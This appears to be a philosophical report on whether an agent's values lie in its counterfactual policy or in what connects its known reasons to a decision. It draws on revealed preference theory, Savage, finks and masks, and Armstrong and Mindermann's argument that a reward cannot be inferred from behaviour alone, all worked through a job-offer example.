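# Locating an agent's values in its counterfactual behaviour or in its introspected reasons

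## The question and the two answers

An agent's values are whatever in it makes it favour some outcomes, or some ways of acting, over others. People often ascribe values to one another without saying where in a person those values are. Someone who says that a colleague values her free time could be describing what she does, what she thinks before she does it, or something underneath both. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz asks "Where do values live in thought?" and finds the straightforward answer incomplete. On that answer, people's values are the explicit representations of value that they use to make decisions.

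This report is about two other answers. One, which we call the counterfactual answer, is that an agent's values are in what it would do across situations, most of which never arise. The other, the interval answer, is that they lie between the reasons the agent knows it has and the decision it reaches.

The rest of this report uses one example. A woman has two job offers. Job A pays $60,000 a year with a 20-minute commute each way, and Job B pays $70,000 with a 50-minute commute. She knows all this and takes A. The counterfactual answer is that her values lie in this choice together with all the choices she would have made if the offers had been different. The interval answer is that they lie in whatever led her from the two considerations, an extra $10,000 a year and an extra hour of free time a day, to the decision to take A.

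### Agents, decisions, preferences and policies

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), a set of notes on what human values would have to be for an AI system to serve them, starts by defining agents as things that cause events, acting as causing events, and deciding as the process that leads to one action rather than another possible one. A commenter on the notes objected that causing events is not enough. A falling rock, for example, also causes events. The commenter held that calling something an agent also requires the idea that it could have done something else, and that this idea belongs to a way of describing the world, not to its basic physics.

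A decision settles which action to take. It differs from a prediction, even when both concern the agent's own future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) introduces the distinction with a player who might predict that she will lose a match. Predicting this requires evidence, such as her opponent's recent form, while deciding to lose would require a reason for losing. The woman with the two offers can likewise ask "Which job will I take?" or "Which job shall I take?", and the same facts about her bear differently on each question. *Prediction and Decision* opposes a tradition going back to Kant in which the two kinds of thinking belong to separate "standpoints" and anyone who combines them is somehow cheating. If the paper is right, the woman may ask both questions in one sitting.

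A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines the notion using two relations, "better than" (A ≻ B) and "equal in value to" (A ∼ B). Strict preference is asymmetric, so if A ≻ B, then it is false that B ≻ A. Most theorists add two conditions. Transitivity requires that whoever ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or holds them equal. In everyday life, people often manage without complete preferences. Someone who likes one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the other four, and the encyclopedia mentions a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

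Preferences compare whole outcomes. Someone who prefers coffee to tea prefers doing something with it, such as drinking it if she is a customer or stocking it if she is a merchant. In the job example, A ≻ B ranks a year of working at A above a year of working at B. The preference is only this ranking, while a value is whatever about the two outcomes leads her to rank A higher. The same preference therefore fits a woman who hates traffic, a woman who wants to be home for dinner, and a woman who distrusts anyone who offers her $70,000.

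*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* describes this gap as a causal order, in which values are inputs to the process that generates decisions and preferences are statistical regularities that appear afterwards in an agent's actions. The exception is that a self-aware agent can notice its own preferences and let them influence what it decides next. The same commenter disagreed, arguing that preferences come neither before nor after decisions because they are patterns at a higher level of description, and that the inputs lie too far below that level to be called "values". So two people could agree on everything that happens in a brain and still disagree about where the values are.

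The last basic term is "policy", which here means a function that assigns an action to every situation the agent could observe. If S is the set of such situations and X the set of possible actions, a policy is a function π from S to X. The woman's actual offers are one situation, s, and π(s) is "take A". The rest of π covers offers she did not receive. An agent need not have written its policy down or be able to state it, because the function may just describe how the agent would choose.

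### Three senses of "reason"

The interval answer depends on the word "reason", which people use in at least three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates them:

- A normative reason is a consideration that really does count in favour of an action, and so helps to justify it.
- A motivating reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the action in the agent's eyes, and in the light of which she acts.
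- An explanatory reason is whatever explains why the action took place, whether or not it justified the action or moved the agent as a consideration.

Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will help reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the government's motivating reason. But if ministers vote for the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the reason that favours the tax differs from the reason that moved the government. Jonathan Dancy, whom the encyclopedia quotes, concludes that there is only one notion of a reason, which people use to answer different questions.

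An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* used only two categories of reasons, explanatory and justifying. Two are enough for its example, in which Galahad sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag out of a murderous hatred of Paraguayans. The hatred explains the act without justifying it. Othello's killing of Desdemona requires three categories. He has no normative reason, because nothing justifies the killing. His motivating reason is her infidelity, which never took place. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing.

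The most important distinction for locating an agent's values is between what moves her and what explains her behaviour. The philosopher Sandis illustrates it with Moody, who grades essays and thinks he goes by merit alone. In fact, his moods affect what he sees in them. For example, a reference to Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian today but might have struck him as imaginative yesterday. Sandis argues that Moody acted on the reference itself rather than on his mood, and that the mood explains why he took the reference as a reason for a low mark.

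All three senses apply to the woman who takes job A. Her motivating reason is that A has the shorter commute. Whether this is a good reason is a separate question. If job B lets its staff work from home after the first month, and she hasn't heard, the commute favours A much less than she thinks. She may also have decided after an hour in a traffic jam, which made 50 minutes in a car seem unbearable. The jam would then help explain her choice, though she would never give it as her reason.

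In the interval answer, a "known reason" is a consideration that the agent can report, before or while deciding, as counting for or against an option. Known reasons are close to motivating reasons but not the same, since the extra $10,000 is a known reason that she did not act on, and she may have acted on a consideration that she could not have reported at the time. The "interval" is whatever takes her from her known reasons to her decision and is not itself one of them. The traffic jam is a problem for this answer because its effect on her is as much a part of the interval as any settled love of free evenings, yet hardly anyone would call that effect one of her values. Anyone who holds the interval answer must explain the difference.

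### Two kinds of counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about how things would have gone had something been otherwise. Two claims about the job example look alike and do quite different work:

- If job B had paid $90,000, she would have taken it.
- If she had taken job B at $70,000, she would have spent 100 minutes a day commuting.

The claim about $90,000 is about what the same agent would do in a different situation. In the notation above, it gives π(s′) for some situation s′ other than the actual one, s. The claim about 100 minutes is about what would happen if she acted differently in the actual situation. If o(s, x) is the outcome of doing x in situation s, this claim gives o(s, take B), even though π(s) is "take A".

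Counterfactual behaviour is what an agent would do in situations that may never occur. The counterfactual answer relies entirely on claims that change the situation, because only these claims describe such behaviour. The 100 minutes are a fact about roads, and would be the same for anyone else who took job B and made the same journey.

Agents do need claims that change the act, because they deliberate with them. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, makes this explicit. It has a rational agent choose the act x with the highest expected utility:

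EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) · U(y)

Here U(y) measures how good outcome y is by the agent's own standards, P_x(y) is the probability that y would come about if she did x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. P_x(y) can differ from the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), which is the probability of y given the news that she did x. For example, people who spend the whole day in bed are ill more often than people who get up, so staying in bed is evidence of illness, but getting up doesn't cure anyone.

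It is hard to say how an agent should compute P_x(y) for an act that it will not in fact perform. The essay *Decision theory* uses Judea Pearl's causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and still arrives at three plausible ways to proceed. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points to the source of the difficulty. Suppose someone in fact defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. Asking what would happen if she cooperated means picturing someone who is the defecting kind right up to the moment of choice and then "magically" cooperates, and no such person could have existed. Changing only the job offer avoids this problem, because the same woman can turn down B at $70,000 and take it at $90,000.

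One way to avoid the magic is to let the past change a little too. A contribution to the discussion of *Why would you do that?* gives the example of a shirt. Someone who supposes that his shirt were a different colour imagines having put on another shirt that morning, rather than the shirt changing colour while he wears it. Perhaps, then, supposing that the woman took job B also means supposing that she had reasons to take it. But a woman with those reasons might care more about money than the actual woman does. Anyone who uses counterfactuals to find out what the actual woman values therefore has to check that the question hasn't become one about someone with different values.

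### What depends on the answer

The two answers differ on what counts as evidence of someone's values. On the counterfactual answer, her taking job A is one of the very many choices she makes or would make, and the best further evidence is her other choices, or sound predictions of them. Her thoughts while deciding help only so far as they help to predict her next choice. On the interval answer, a single decision may be better evidence than a hundred choices for which we know only the result, provided we can find out what she knew, what she counted for and against A, and how she got from there to choosing it.

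Inferring values from behaviour has its own difficulty. Without some assumption about how well an agent pursues what it wants, too many combinations of wants and competence fit the same acts. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* lists this among the problems of preference models. The choice of A fits a woman who wants free time and chooses sensibly, but it also fits one who wants money above all and reliably panics when she has to choose. If the two women would make the same choice in every possible situation, someone who holds the counterfactual answer would have to say that they have the same values. Someone who holds the interval answer would see this as the clearest sign that the counterfactual answer leaves something out.

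Both answers allow an agent to be wrong about her own values, but in different ways. Suppose she says that no salary would get her to drive 50 minutes to work, but she would in fact do it for $90,000. On the counterfactual answer, she has made a false prediction about herself. On the interval answer, she could honestly list every reason she is aware of and still not have stated her values, because they are by definition not among those reasons. How often people are wrong is disputed. In *Why Did You Really Do It?*, Gascón cites studies in which the reasons people gave afterwards were not what their actions had depended on. But the five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found that participants were often highly accurate about how they had chosen.

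It can also be unclear whether there was a mistake at all. Suppose that after a year at job A she wishes she had taken the money. The title of *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* suggests that she never knew what she valued. A reader of that essay thought instead that values change, and compared a person growing up to wine maturing in a barrel, which becomes something it wasn't before. Another reply used a distinction from Bayesian decision theory, in which an outcome's actual utility stays fixed while its expected utility changes as the agent learns more. Whether her values changed during the year then depends on whether "values" means expected utility, which changed, or actual utility, which stayed the same while she learned about it.

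The two answers also differ on commitments that nothing has yet tested. Suppose she resolved years ago never to take a job that would keep her from dinner with her children, and no such offer has ever come. On the counterfactual answer, whether the resolution already marks a value depends on whether she would keep it or give way to the first large salary, and nobody, including her, may ever find out. On the interval answer, the resolution is one more known reason, because she can report it, and her values would show in what she did with it when the offer came. She could reply that resolving was itself a decision, with its own reasons and its own interval, and so has already expressed something. That seems right, but she didn't have to give anything up when she made that decision.

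## Values as what an agent would do

Stated exactly, the counterfactual answer is that an agent's values are whatever its policy expresses over all situations. The woman's policy π expresses a preference for A over B if π(s) is "take A" in a situation s where she believes A and B are her only options. A value is a pattern across many such preferences. Suppose she turns down B at $70,000, would take it at $90,000, and would be indifferent at $82,000. Then the extra hour a day is worth $22,000 a year to her, even if she has never thought about the figure.

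On this view, agents with the same policy must have the same values, so there is a single function F that takes a policy and returns the values of whoever has it. People who accept this can still disagree about what values are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs in social science only redescribe how people are disposed to behave, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena, as electrons are. A behaviourist thinks the woman's values are just the pattern in π. A mentalist can also accept that F exists, if he thinks her values are inside her and can be worked out from π alone.

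A policy in this sense differs from updateless choice, in which an agent picks a plan in advance and sticks to it regardless of what she later learns. The counterfactual answer also differs from "counterfactual utility" in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026). There, the worth of a decision depends partly on what the unchosen options would have led to, as when a doctor counts killing a patient with a new drug as worse than failing to save one with the old drug.

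### Ramsey, Samuelson and Savage

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1926 how to measure someone's wants and beliefs together from her choices among bets. The obstacle is that accepting a bet depends both on how much she wants the prize and on how likely she thinks she is to win it. Ramsey's way round this was to look for a proposition p that she doesn't care about in itself and believes to degree one half. Suppose she would rather have a trip to Rome than a new coat, and yet is indifferent between "Rome if p, the coat if not" and "the coat if p, Rome if not". She must then think p as likely as not. Bets on p allow Ramsey to compare differences in value and so to build a scale of utility, u. With the scale he can measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between x for certain and "y if q, z if not", her degree of belief in q is

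P(q) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z))

The economist Paul Samuelson, by contrast, wanted in 1938 to rid economics of utility altogether, because most economists thought that nobody could measure it (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). He tried to derive the same results about demand from restrictions on what people visibly buy. His main restriction was that if someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the other when she could afford the first. Suppose apples and loaves cost $1 each, and she buys 8 apples and 2 loaves when 4 apples and 6 loaves would also have cost $10. The next week a loaf costs $2, and she spends $16 on 4 apples and 6 loaves, although her old basket would have cost $12. Her purchases break the restriction, and no fixed ranking of baskets explains both weeks if she prefers more of each good to less.

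Houthakker showed in 1950 that further restrictions of this kind yield everything economists had derived from utility, and Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The programme was meant to abolish utility, but economists now use its tools to fit a utility function to the choices they have observed and predict the ones they haven't.

"Revealed preference" refers to this research programme and to two claims that people often confuse with it. The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The second is that preferences are simply patterns in choice. Beck tries to refute this second claim, which is the closest to the counterfactual answer.

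Leonard Savage, a statistician, brought probability and utility together in 1954. He defined an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, and assumed that the agent ranks all such acts. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she ranks act f at least as high as act g just when

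Σ_s P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ_s P(s) · u(g(s))

The sums run over the possible states s. The ranking includes acts that nobody will ever offer her, such as one that delivers a dry picnic in the state where it rains all day. Samuelson had turned to behaviour because it was observable, but nearly all the choices in Savage's ranking are unobservable. Anyone who locates an agent's values in her whole policy therefore needs a better reason than observability.

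### Turning choices into numbers

To measure how much the woman values sums of money, an experimenter first fixes a scale by setting u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Both numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 on a Celsius thermometer. He then offers her either a sure $40 or a 50% chance of $100, and finds that she doesn't mind which she gets. If she ranks gambles by expected utility, then

u($40) = 0.5 · u($100) + 0.5 · u($0) = 0.5

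The first $40 is worth as much to her as the next $60. If she is also indifferent between a sure $15 and a 50% chance of $40, then u($15) = 0.25. The experimenter can now predict choices she has never faced. She should take the sure $15 over a 20% chance of $100, since 0.25 is more than 0.2, but she should prefer a 30% chance of $100 to the sure $15.

This works only for people whose choices fit some such scale, and many people's don't. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, which Koch and colleagues set out with figures from Kahneman and Tversky. Most people take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. But most also take a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. With u($0) = 0, taking the sure $3,000 implies

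u($3,000) > 0.8 · u($4,000)

Taking the 20% chance implies that 0.25 · u($3,000) < 0.2 · u($4,000). Dividing by 0.25 gives

u($3,000) < 0.8 · u($4,000)

No utility function satisfies both. These people still have a policy, and it may well express something, such as an attachment to certainty. So F can't simply be a rule for finding the u that fits.

### Why actual acts are not enough

People get to act on only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. Nor has anyone had the chance to respond to technologies that haven't been invented or disasters that haven't happened. It seems more natural to say that he already has this value, and would act on it if he found a scorpion, than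 to say that he lacks it because he has never acted on it.

Another common argument, though a weaker one than the scorpion, is that people can say what they value without giving anything up. The woman loses nothing by announcing that no salary would get her to drive 50 minutes to work, but when she chooses between two jobs, she loses the one she turns down. This is a reason to trust her choices over her announcements, but it supports the counterfactual answer less than it first appears to. Most of the choices in π never arise, and asking her what she would do in them only produces more announcements. Experimenters can partly fix this by having her make fifty choices and then carrying out one of them, drawn at random, so that any of the fifty might be real. Nobody can do this for choices about earthquakes or her children.

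De Font-Reaulx himself takes values to be psychological facts, and he thinks that people predict one another's unexpressed values by way of other values. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens the health and bodily safety that nearly everyone cares about. In another of his examples, Miriam wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. If having the flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 2%, then being vaccinated is worth

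(−100 × 0.02) − (−100 × 0.10) = 8

De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function leaves this structure out. It can record that Miriam ranks vaccination above no vaccination, but not that she does so because of the flu. The objection is fair to raise against a utility function, but a whole policy also includes what Miriam would do if she came to believe the vaccine had no effect. If she would then stop wanting it, she wanted it to avoid the flu.

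### Choices that are mistakes

People sometimes choose what they don't want. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Her choice seems to express a taste for wasabi by the spoonful. The counterfactual answer can handle this case because the preferences it ascribes to Sam depend on what she believes her options are. If she believed the green paste was wasabi, she would leave it alone.

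Some behaviour is harder for a behaviourist to account for than behaviour based on false beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. These people need not have been wrong about what was on sale. If π contains everything they would do, it includes this effect, so a behaviourist would seem to have to say that people whose numbers ended in high digits valued the goods more, which hardly anyone would accept.

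One reply is to distinguish the correct answer to a question about someone's preferences from the answer she would give. Someone who finds that she misread a question doesn't want her reply to count, by definition, as the truth about her. On this view, π is imperfect evidence of her values because it includes her errors. There can even be correct answers to questions that nobody could ask her, such as which of two complete histories of the world she prefers, because reading a description of either would take more than a lifetime.

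It is hard to tell which choices reflect an agent's values and which are mistakes. Suppose there is a third job, C, and the woman would take A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking fits all three choices, but three rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) each fit two of them, with the remaining choice counted as a mistake. Nothing in the three choices favours one of these rankings over the others.

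We have to judge which conditions are good ones before we can say that the correct answer is what she would choose if she were well informed, calm and in no hurry. Using only that part of π seems sensible, but a person who values spontaneity might trust her hurried choices most. The same problem arises in the Allais paradox, where an attachment to certainty could be a value or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in the paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

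### Tests that change the agent

Asking what the woman would choose if she were calm and well informed raises a further problem, because she might then care about different things. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope gave the name "conditional fallacy" to the mistake of defining a fact about a thing by what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition would change the fact. Suppose the woman now puts dinner with her children above any salary, but an offer of $500,000 would make her care more about money and take the job. Her policy is then to take the job, even though today she puts dinner first.

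In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a device he called an electro-fink. It detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire, and makes the wire live for as long as they touch. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead. The $500,000 offer works on the woman in the same way. A disposition can also be present all along without showing itself, as when packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Philosophers call this masking. A woman who wants her evenings free but can't bring herself to refuse anyone in person has a masked value.

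Ramsey already knew that offering someone a bet may alter her opinions. He compared this to measuring an electric field by bringing in a charge, which may shift the charges that produce the field. Schwarz, in *Three kinds of preference*, gives an example in which the change happens to a perfectly rational agent. A very reliable predictor has already guessed which of three options she will choose, and her choice has no effect on the guess. Her payoffs are:

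| | Predictor guessed A | Predictor guessed B | Predictor guessed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| She chooses B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| She chooses C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

B has a higher expected utility than A whenever she thinks the chance that the predictor guessed C is greater than 1/11. Suppose that before she has to choose, she gives the three guesses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then A is worth 6.4 to her, B 7.6 and C 7.8. When she has to choose, if she leans towards C, she becomes confident that the predictor guessed C, and B looks better. If she leans towards B, she becomes confident that it guessed B, and A looks better. If she leans towards A, no other option beats it, so she ends up choosing A, the option she ranked lowest before the choice came up. Schwarz concludes that choices at most reveal a third kind of preference, distinct from both the causal and the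 evidential rankings that decision theorists usually discuss.

A defender of the counterfactual answer can simply accept that an agent's values include this third kind of preference. For finks, the best-known repair is David Lewis's, from 1997. Roughly, he asks what the thing would do if it kept, for long enough, whatever inside it now underlies the disposition. In the woman's case, he would ask what she would do if she were offered $500,000 and the offer left her as she is. She would refuse it, which is the right result. But the repair relies on something inside her staying fixed, and nobody can tell from her behaviour what that is. It also doesn't solve the problem of masks, since packing leaves the glass as fragile as it was.

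Considering more situations can reveal some masked values. If the woman could refuse by letter, her wish for free evenings would show. This method fails only if the mask is present in every situation. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called the Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the weather but can't do anything at all. They would behave the same way in every situation whether they hoped for sun or rain. A defender of the counterfactual view could deny that they value anything, or could ask what they would do if they had legs, though giving them legs would change far more than their situation.

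### Splitting behaviour into wants and competence

The woman's indifference between $40 and the gamble has another explanation. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her, so that u($40) = 0.4, but she treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%. The gamble is then worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to her, the same as $40, so she is indifferent.

More choices can separate the two explanations. Suppose the prizes now depend on the toss of a coin, and she turns out to be indifferent within each of these pairs:

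- $0 on heads and $68 on tails, or $15 on heads and $40 on tails.
- $15 on heads and $68 on tails, or $40 either way.

Let h and t be the weights that she gives to heads and tails, whatever they are. The two indifferences give

h · [u($15) − u($0)] = t · [u($68) − u($40)]

h · [u($40) − u($15)] = t · [u($68) − u($40)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so u($15) − u($0) = u($40) − u($15). Going from $0 to $15 is worth as much to her as going from $15 to $40, so a dollar can't always be worth the same to her.

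The weights cancel here only on the assumption that she multiplies utilities by fixed weights and picks the larger total. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without assumptions about how people choose. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system works out from someone's behaviour what she is trying to get. They split the agent into a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her rationality, irrationality and bias. A pair (p, R) fits her policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer can't help.

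Even so, every possible reward function fits. Whatever R is, there is a planner that turns it into π. Three of the pairs are especially simple:

- **Rational:** the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. R gives 1 to whatever the woman would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this account she is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
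- **Anti-rational:** the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and R is the negative of the one above. She wants to do anything except what she does, and fails every time.
- **Indifferent:** the planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and R is 0 everywhere. She wants nothing.

The natural response is that these are absurd, and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take any pair (p, R) that fits π. A short program can apply p to R and so obtain π, and a few more lines can wrap π up as one of the three absurd pairs. If all this takes at most c extra bits, then

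K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so all three absurd pairs are within c bits of the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs adds just as little complexity, so for any sensible account of what the woman wants and how she goes wrong, there is another about as simple on which she wants the opposite.

Two opposite accounts of what an agent wants can both be plausible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand, the two reward functions are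 exact negatives of each other. Her decision procedure could show which one she has, since agents that behave alike can differ internally. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards could also show this, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting that behaviour already requires substantial assumptions about how people work.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If the measure also counts a program's running time, the indifferent planner still does well, because it takes no longer to run than π itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

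The inequality shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but it leaves open whether the sensible pair is the simplest. If the shortest way to describe what the woman would do is to describe her wants and her biases, then the absurd pairs are that description with a few lines added. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is not the simplest, and their reasons are informal. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It also has to specify which of her habits are biases, and cultures and individuals differ on that.

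The size of c also matters. A standard way to favour simple explanations is to give each one a weight of 2^−K, so that an explanation 10 bits longer than another is about a thousand times less probable. A small difference in length could therefore be enough to reject the absurd pairs. But when two pairs have opposite wants, which one is 10 bits shorter can depend on the programming language, so an observer who relied on length could reach opposite conclusions about what the woman wants depending on the language he used.

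People regularly agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which suggests that the problem has some solution. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", such as ideas about what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have got from observation alone. De Font-Reaulx relies on such assumptions in his example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake, but this reasoning is sound only because the observer assumes that Ben tries to get what he likes. Koch and colleagues deal with a related problem, that a high value may come either from thinking a state likely or from caring about what happens in it. They recover a unique utility function by having the decision-maker rank policies across different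 states of the world as well as within one. They too assume axioms about how her rankings fit together, so neither proposal derives someone's wants from her policy alone.

The planner-reward split also matters for tests that change the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine someone who can use drugs, propaganda or brain surgery to make a person act perfectly in line with wants he has chosen for her. Her policy includes what she would do after such an intervention. This policy is consistent with her being rational throughout and having different wants afterwards, but it is equally consistent with her wants staying the same while the intervention forces her to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an action overrides her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy scores poorly on that function. But an observer has to know her reward function before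 applying this test.

This is a serious problem for a mentalist who thinks that the woman's values are inside her and that her policy reveals them, because the policy reveals them only when combined with assumptions from another source. A behaviourist can reply that there is no hidden R to find and that her values are just the pattern in π. But then he has no grounds for setting aside the choices that she herself would call mistakes.

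### Preferences as evaluations or as choices

Philosophers of economics have argued over the behaviourist reply for years. Daniel Hausman holds that the preferences in economic models are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options against each other, and subjective because the ranking depends on how the agent understands those options. They are total because everything that influences her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, does so through the ranking. A total evaluation need not be careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim. It is a state of mind that causes choices when it combines with beliefs, so it can't be identical with those choices.

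Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter wants one candidate to win, but she can choose only how to vote. Players in a game care about outcomes that depend on the other player's move. The counterfactual answer can extend to cases where the voter alone decides the election, but having that power might change what she cares about, which is Shope's problem again. Beck adds that if preferring falafel to kebab is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" doesn't explain her choice, since it means only that she chose it because she chose it.

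The main recent defence of the behavioural reading is Johanna Thoma's. For her, "someone prefers a to b" means that she does or would choose a over b. The "would" brings this close to the counterfactual answer, although her claim is about economic models, not human values in general. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) grants the critics that choices mean little without beliefs, so she puts the beliefs into the description of the options. As Beck reports it, the description must agree with what the agent believes about her options and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. Sam's choice is then described as "a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream", and economists need not say what motivated her.

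Thoma also argues that the mental alternative fits people badly. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To capture both choices in one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma doubts that people have attitudes this detailed. On the day without a meeting, the woman just thinks she would like a coffee. If the detailed ranking isn't in her mind, it must be a summary of what she would choose.

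Hausman replies that ordinary choices are no more detailed than ordinary desires. The woman who drinks coffee on one quiet day may drink tea on the next because she has a sore throat. Consistency across all circumstances is an idealisation whether preferences are choices or states of mind, so it supports neither view.

Beck objects to the requirement that a description include any feature that would change the agent's choice. Such features change her choice because she cares about them, Beck argues, so an economist who looks for them is looking for her motives. This seems right about how economists would find the features, but it doesn't refute Thoma, because a behaviourist can list the features that affect someone's choices without saying why.

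Beck imagines an economist who sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings and concludes that she always ranks coffee above tea. This conclusion accurately summarises what she has done so far, but it is false as a claim about whatever in her produces the choices. The example counts heavily against anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices, but less against Thoma, whose account includes the tea that the woman would drink before a meeting. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the charge of circularity differently, by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. On a unificationist view, to explain something is to bring many facts under one pattern, and a preference can do this for many choices without causing any of them.

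Hausman's final objection is that a disposition to choose which depends on a belief is already a mental preference. For example, he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. To say that he would choose the toast is to say that he is now disposed to choose it if he comes to believe he has the choice. Thoma can accept the disposition without saying what underlies it, and she counts this as an advantage, since economists then don't have to wait for psychologists to agree. Beck answers that functionalism has the same advantage. On that view, a preference is whatever in the agent plays a certain causal role, and an economist can say that something plays it without knowing what it is.

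By this point the two sides are not far apart. Two people with the same beliefs can get the same job offer, and one may accept it while the other declines. Some difference between them that existed before the offer must explain their choices. A behaviourist can accept this and still locate their values in their choices, but must then explain why the word "values" should refer to the choices rather than to what produces them.

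## Values as what lies between known reasons and a decision

The woman's known reasons are B's extra $10,000 a year and A's extra hour a day. These reasons don't determine her decision by themselves, because a second woman could report the same two and choose B. On the interval answer, the first woman's values are in whatever else leads her from these reasons to choosing A.

People can mean three different things by this:

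- On the missing-premise reading, K is an incomplete argument for taking A, and her value is the premise that would complete it, such as "an hour a day is worth more to me than $10,000 a year". She relies on the premise without stating it.
- On the process reading, her value is the weighing itself, meaning whatever goes on in her that gives the hour more influence than the money. It need not be anything she could accept or reject, as she could a sentence.
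- On the free-choice reading, neither a hidden premise nor a weighing settles the matter. Her reasons leave both jobs open, and her value lies in her choosing A.

Suppose she says afterwards that she could just as well have gone the other way. She may be right on the free-choice reading, but on the missing-premise reading she has overlooked the premise that decided her choice.

### What taking job A shows

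Let w be the amount per year that the extra hour a day is worth to her. If only time and money matter to her here, and she chooses the option she values more, then her choosing A shows only that w is more than $10,000. It could be $10,001 or $500,000.

Raising B's salary while keeping the commutes the same narrows the range. An exact point of indifference is hard to find, so suppose that she would still take A if B paid $81,000 but would switch to B at $82,000. Then w lies between $21,000 and $22,000. An hour a day is 230 hours over 230 working days, so she prices each hour at between $91 and $96. That is nearly three times the $33 or so an hour that she would earn at job A, working eight hours a day, which suggests that w includes more than the value of the time itself. She may hate traffic, or her children may eat dinner during that hour. If they ate later, w might drop to $5,000. Anyone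 who says that her value is the missing premise has to decide whether they mean the figure or whatever explains it.

Now suppose she works out the figure herself and says, before her next decision, that an hour a day is worth about $21,500 a year to her. She can report this as counting for A, so it belongs in K, and the interval now contains only the step from three known reasons to a decision. This is a difficulty for the missing-premise reading. If her value was the unstated figure, it is no longer in the interval, although she values her evenings as much as before. Someone could reply that the figure was her value only while it was unstated, but then whether she has the value depends on how articulate she is.

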